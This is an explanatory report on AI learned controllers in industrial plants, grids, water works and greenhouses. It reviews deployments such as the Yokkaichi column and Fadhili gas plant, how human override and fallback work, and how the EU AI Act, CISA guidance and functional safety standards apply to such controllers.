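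The manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Hand-written limits restrict what the controller can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active. Operators can also switch the controller off and return to normal operation.

However, normal operation meant that operators adjusted these two valves by hand. The backup therefore depends partly on their skill, which they have had little reason to practise since 2022. New staff may never have controlled the column for a full shift. The plant would benefit from regular manual drills like those suggested for growers, especially as ENEOS gave the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for its interest in AI.

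The operators were also hesitant to use their override. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant staff member recalls that operators phoned him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Evidently they left it running each time, so the absence of manual takeovers reflects his judgement as well as the controller's performance. In an emergency, a phone call could take too long, so a plant should tell operators in advance that they may stop the controller without asking.

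Yokogawa and ENEOS report that the controller uses 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level in the column than manual control did. This figure doesn't cover the whole plant's steam consumption. They compared the controller with earlier operation and didn't alternate the two methods. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but a trial that alternated them might have given a somewhat different figure.

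The safety record is harder to interpret. By the formula used earlier for clean records, 35 days without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 8.2% a day, and four years with a rate as high as about 0.2% a day. The four-year figure would be useful if one controller had run unchanged throughout. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. In a later case study, it reported that a new version, modified with trial data, started in April 2022 after the maintenance shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if the four years include the first trial, they cover at least two versions.

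### From one column to a standard product

Yokogawa has since installed several learned controllers that work together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. A solvent called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the solvent. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a serious failure could endanger people as well as waste energy.

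The approach resembled the one at Yokkaichi. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the controllers were trained in a simulator, checked for reliability, and then installed in three phases, each covering more of the process. They run through Yokogawa's existing plant control system so that its safety functions still apply.

Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* reports early results of 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. Both articles repeat the companies' announcement, which describes the evaluation as still under way. Fewer manual interventions can also mean that operators have stopped checking, as with overrides in a greenhouse.

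Learned control is also becoming an ordinary product. The latest version of Yokogawa's plant control system, CENTUM, went on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, the learned controller runs inside the same field controller as the conventional loops, and operators monitor it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop.

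This removes the improvised connections that caused trouble in some greenhouses and buildings. But it also puts the learned controller on the same hardware as the loops that might have to take over from it, so one fault could disable both. Plants would still need interlocks on separate equipment. Because the display is familiar, operators may also expect the learned controller to behave as predictably as a PID loop, although it can respond very differently in conditions it hasn't encountered.

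### How far outsiders have checked the results

These deployments differ in how they measured success and in who reported it:

| Deployment | Time in control | Fallback | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | About nine months by mid-2018 | Existing rules | Past performance | Google and DeepMind |
| University plant and mixed-use building | Alternate days for three months each | Tuned rules | The rules, on alternate days | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
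| Indiana house | One month | Thermostat | Constant setpoint, adjusted for weather | Mostly university researchers |
| Yokkaichi column | Over four years | Manual valve control | Earlier manual control | ENEOS and Yokogawa |
| Fadhili gas plant | No duration given | Existing plant controls | No baseline given | Aramco and Yokogawa |

The shortest deployments have the best comparisons, and the longest deployment has one of the weakest. A company satisfied with a controller has little reason to switch it off every other day, but without such tests it can't tell how much the controller still saves.

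Safety data are even scarcer. Yokkaichi is the only site in the table with a published number of manual takeovers, and that number covers just the first 35 days. The companies presumably have the missing data, because plant control systems normally log operators' actions. Publishing the number of takeovers and automatic removals per 1,000 hours would help other owners without revealing how the controller works.

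None of these accounts reports an accident or damage caused by a learned controller. That is encouraging, but companies rarely publicise projects they abandoned after a failure, so successful projects are probably over-represented.

### Power grids

Researchers have published many learned controllers for power grids, but almost all of the learning takes place in simulators. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes only a few examples that use a real environment, mainly low-risk ones such as energy management in buildings.

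Solar and wind power make supply less predictable, and grid operators have to solve large optimisation problems repeatedly as conditions change. Learning is attractive because a trained network can produce an approximate answer almost immediately.

Most grid limits are hard to guarantee because they apply at every moment. Limits on voltages and power flows are especially hard because voltages and flows depend on the whole network in complicated ways.

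Some learned controllers treat voltage limits as a penalty. One that Su and colleagues describe adds up the amount by which each point on the network strays more than 5% from its normal voltage:

$$\sum_i \max\big(|v_i-1|-0.05,\ 0\big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage at point i as a fraction of its normal value. One point at 1.08 adds 0.03 to the total, and so do six points at 1.055 together. The penalty is the same in both cases, although the first could damage equipment that would tolerate the second. Training with this penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, so Su and colleagues class it as a soft constraint.

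Safety layers and shields can enforce hard limits in theory, but Su and colleagues note that the guarantee may not hold on a real grid, because simulators are inexact and demand and renewable supply are uncertain. Human override also helps less on a grid than in a greenhouse, because some grid disturbances spread within seconds and only automatic protection can respond in time.

For now, learned control is more likely to affect a grid through the buildings connected to it. A mistake in one house has no noticeable effect on the grid, but many houses running the same software could all switch equipment on or off at once. If 100,000 homes each switched on a 3 kW heat pump at 6:00, when the Indiana schedule raised its target, demand would jump by 300 MW. Suppliers could reduce this risk by staggering start times and updating a small share of homes first.

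### Water

None of the deployments above ran a waterworks, so their results apply to water treatment only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some parts of the work than for others.

Deciding when to pump water into a reservoir is a good candidate for learned control. As in a chiller plant, operators can meter the energy used and detect mistakes, in this case with a level sensor, and they often have hours to correct them. Hand-written limits on the water level would prevent the worst outcomes regardless of the controller's output.

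Disinfection is more dangerous, because if a controller adds too little chlorine, unsafe water could reach customers before a laboratory test detects bacteria. Sewage treatment often depends on bacteria. A few hours of bad settings can kill them, and a new population may take weeks to grow.

Most of the water utilities in the SANS survey mentioned earlier had confirmed that they could run manually. A utility with this advantage could try a learned controller on its pumps and leave chlorine dosing to conventional loops and interlocks.

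## What law and standards require

What evidence the owner of a learned controller must provide, and to whom, depends mainly on whether a failure could injure people and whether the site supplies an essential service. A waterworks in the European Union may need formal documentation of the controller that a national authority can inspect. A greenhouse usually needs much less, and very few rules protect the crop itself.

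### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, the failure of such a component could endanger people on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety matters such as performance or efficiency doesn't qualify unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

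That exception matters because owners usually install learned controllers to save money rather than to protect people. A supplier might sell a chlorine-dosing controller to save chemicals, but too small a dose could make people ill. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), notes that software whose failure could cause such harm can count as a safety component, whatever purpose the provider states.

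The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat infrastructure AI as high-risk if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by triggering a safe stop, but not if it only optimises cost or efficiency. Providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The duties apply only if a member state has formally designated the operator as a critical entity.

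On this reading, a controller that schedules pumps probably isn't high-risk if separate switches protect the water level, but one that shuts off contaminated water probably is. The chlorine controller is harder to classify. A utility would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading for it, because the Commission published its draft guidelines before the new definition became law and the guidelines aren't binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

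An owner can't count on avoiding the high-risk classification by keeping a person in charge. The draft states that human involvement doesn't change the classification, yet some of the European Commission's examples seem to depend on it. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page treats software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but treats similar software as not high-risk when an operator checks the anomalies it finds. An owner who relies on that distinction should record the reasons.

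Suppliers may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, because operators can keep that status confidential. A utility can still require in its purchase contract that the product comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

### Duties, oversight and dates

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under their own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A utility that builds its own controller is both. The provider must manage risks, document the training data, test accuracy and robustness, and keep a technical file for the national market surveillance authority. For infrastructure, providers assess their own compliance. The deployer must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents.

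Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it in a safe state.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no response time. So a plant could have a stop button that meets the wording but that nobody can reach in time to prevent damage. Results from the timing test described earlier would be much better evidence than a photograph of the button. As with the greenhouse's emergency stop, a "safe state" can't simply mean that everything is off.

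The European Union postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. For infrastructure they were originally due on 2 August 2026. The dates that now matter are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | All professional users of AI must support their staff's AI literacy; the EU relaxed this duty in July 2026 |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
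| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and matching requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system already in service when the AI Act's duties for it begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked. Many older guides still give the original dates.

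### Farms and greenhouses

Farms and greenhouses are not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure, and the Commission's draft describes that list as exhaustive. The EU's directive on critical entities does cover large-scale food production, but the Act includes only some of the directive's sectors. A greenhouse operator that also sells electricity or district heat should check whether its government has designated it for that service.

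A safety component is high-risk only if it serves one of the listed sectors or belongs to certain regulated products. The definition of a safety component mentions property, but whether that covers a frozen crop does not affect the classification here.

The law does reach greenhouses through those products. Motorised vents, moving screens and harvesting robots are machinery. The Digital Omnibus exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct technical requirements, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. That regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and under it a machine may not alter its own safety settings in a way that could create a hazard.

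Boilers come under the rules for pressure equipment, to which the AI Act still applies directly. A learned component in a boiler's safety function could therefore be high-risk from August 2028.

A climate controller that only sends setpoints to equipment with its own safeguards probably avoids these requirements. Someone still has to check that a remote command can't close a vent on a worker. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must assess such risks against current technical standards until harmonised ones are published.

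Farm animals have more legal protection than crops. Since 1998, EU law has required a backup system and an alarm wherever animals depend on artificial ventilation, whether a thermostat or a neural network controls the fans. Farmers must test the alarm regularly.

### The CISA guidance

The most directly relevant government advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

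The agencies advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If owners use AI, they should limit how much it actively controls without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic, owners should add points at which a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor prompts a person to step in.

Every AI-enabled process should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens. They should also maintain operators' manual skills, log the AI's inputs and outputs, test the AI away from the live plant first, and obtain the contractual right to switch AI features off. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

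Google's data-centre cooling system had many of these features by 2018. It fits less well with the agencies' preference for sending data out of the plant without giving outside software lasting access to the plant. That arrangement suits software that only gives advice, but a cloud controller has to send commands back in. Running the controller on site avoids most of this conflict.

The guidance gives no numerical limits for response times or failure rates, so an owner can't use it alone to show that a fallback is good enough.

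### Functional safety

Functional safety standards set numerical targets. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people, property or the environment. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. Neither is a law in itself, but regulators and insurers often use them as benchmarks for good practice.

Engineers begin with a hazard, such as excess pressure, and work out how far a protective function must reduce the risk. They then assign a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions needed no more than once a year, the levels are:

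| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Trials without a failure to show this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 29,956 |

The last column isn't part of the standards. It applies the earlier formula for clean records to the least demanding end of each level. Engineers normally calculate the failure probability from the known failure rates of simple parts instead:

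$$\text{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A device's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about λT/2, where λ is the rate at which it breaks without anyone noticing and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a hidden fault lasts, on average, half the time between tests before a test reveals it. A pressure cut-off that breaks once in 25 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of 0.04 × 1 / 2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. Tables list failure rates for devices like this, but no comparable table exists for neural networks.

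A learned controller can affect this calculation even if it has no part in the protective function. Suppose the owner accepts one dangerous overpressure in 500 years. If the conventional controller lets the pressure reach the limit once in ten years, the cut-off can fail no more than 1 time in 50, which is within SIL 1. A learned controller that lets this happen once a year would need a cut-off that fails no more than 1 time in 500, which requires SIL 2. Testing the cut-off monthly would bring its PFD down to about 1 in 600, but the standards also set requirements for design and redundancy, so more testing might not be enough.

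IEC 61511 also requires engineers to assume that any controller not built to the safety standard fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

Engineers keep the protective cut-off separate from the controller so that a single faulty thermometer or computer can't both create a danger and disable the protection against it. Separation also lets engineers retrain the controller without recertifying the cut-off, provided the new version doesn't trigger the cut-off more often than they assumed when certifying it.

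### Standards for AI and for farm machinery

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives more detailed advice on AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Most learned controllers in greenhouses, cooling plants and chemical works fall into the second category.

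This document is a technical report, so it describes methods and doesn't set requirements that an owner could certify against. A series of technical specifications is meant to replace it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements. Part 3 will contain the worked examples, and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. The UK standards body BSI lists the same three uses in the scope of the new series, so conventional protection around a learned controller remains a recognised approach.

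Farm machinery has its own standards. ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of control systems on tractors and other mobile machines, and grades them from "a" to "e" instead of using SILs. ISO 18497 covers partly and fully autonomous machines, including how they detect obstacles and where they may work. Both would apply to a driverless sprayer, but they were not written for a fixed greenhouse heating system. No standard in this group sets a reliability target for keeping a crop alive.

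### Evidence for two controllers

Suppose one learned controller sets pipe temperatures and vent positions in the example greenhouse. Another runs the pumps and sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks that its government has designated as a critical entity. Their owners would need roughly this evidence, some of it required by law and some simply good practice:

| Evidence | Greenhouse | Waterworks |
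|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A short note on why the high-risk duties don't apply, and the machine makers' declarations of conformity | A reasoned classification and, if the controller is high-risk, the provider's technical file |
| Hazards | Workers near vents, boiler faults, frost and overheating | Too little or too much chlorine, a chlorine leak, burst pipes, loss of supply |
| Separate protection | Tests of the vent stops, boiler cut-outs and a frost thermostat with its own sensor | SIL calculations and test records for the level switches and for a second chlorine analyser that can stop the supply |
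| Human oversight | A timed night drill | Timed takeovers on every shift, with names and training records |
| Performance | Results from each stage of the handover | The same, plus how often the controller triggers the protective system |
| Changes | A log of versions, with the old policy ready to restore | The same, plus approval of each change by someone who didn't make it |
| Who may ask for it | Workplace safety inspector, insurer | Market surveillance authority, drinking-water regulator, safety assessor, insurer |

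The waterworks could shorten its list by controlling the chlorine with a conventional loop. The learned controller would then run only the pumps, and the case for treating it as high-risk would be much weaker.

### Whether the rules fit controllers that keep learning

Keeping the learned part outside the safety function makes certification manageable, because an assessor can examine a cut-off that stays the same for years while the controller changes every night. If a learned safety function had to be proven to SIL 2 by trials, each new version would need 299 trials without a failure, which would be close to impossible with daily retraining.

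Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn in service, the provider can describe the expected changes in the original assessment, and those changes don't require a new one. For the chlorine controller, the provider might specify the permitted dose range, the retraining procedure and the tests that each version must pass. The exemption for older systems is less clear, because the Act doesn't cover whether nightly retraining can add up to a significant change in design. An owner should therefore ask the authority before relying on the exemption.

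There is also a reasonable argument for leaving crops out. Growers bear the loss themselves, so they already have a strong reason to be careful, and they know their plants better than an inspector would. Certification could cost more than the €2,000 per crop that the controller in the example greenhouse might save on heating.

A grower can't easily judge a neural network bought from a supplier, and has few legal remedies if it fails. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as a commercial crop. Interlocks also don't help much with slow losses such as mould, because no single reading shows when to stop.

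The rules may also not cover harm spread over many small sites. In the earlier example of 100,000 heat pumps switching on together, no single home is critical infrastructure. The Commission's list of electricity services includes companies that pool customers' demand, and a government could designate one of them as critical. But the rules might not cover a thermostat maker that only sends the same update to every home.

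Separate protection is still the right basis for certification. But the grower needs a contract to cover any protection for the crop that the law doesn't provide. It should state the temperature limits, the fallback, the grower's access to the logs, how much notice the supplier must give before an update, and who pays if the controller lets the greenhouse freeze.
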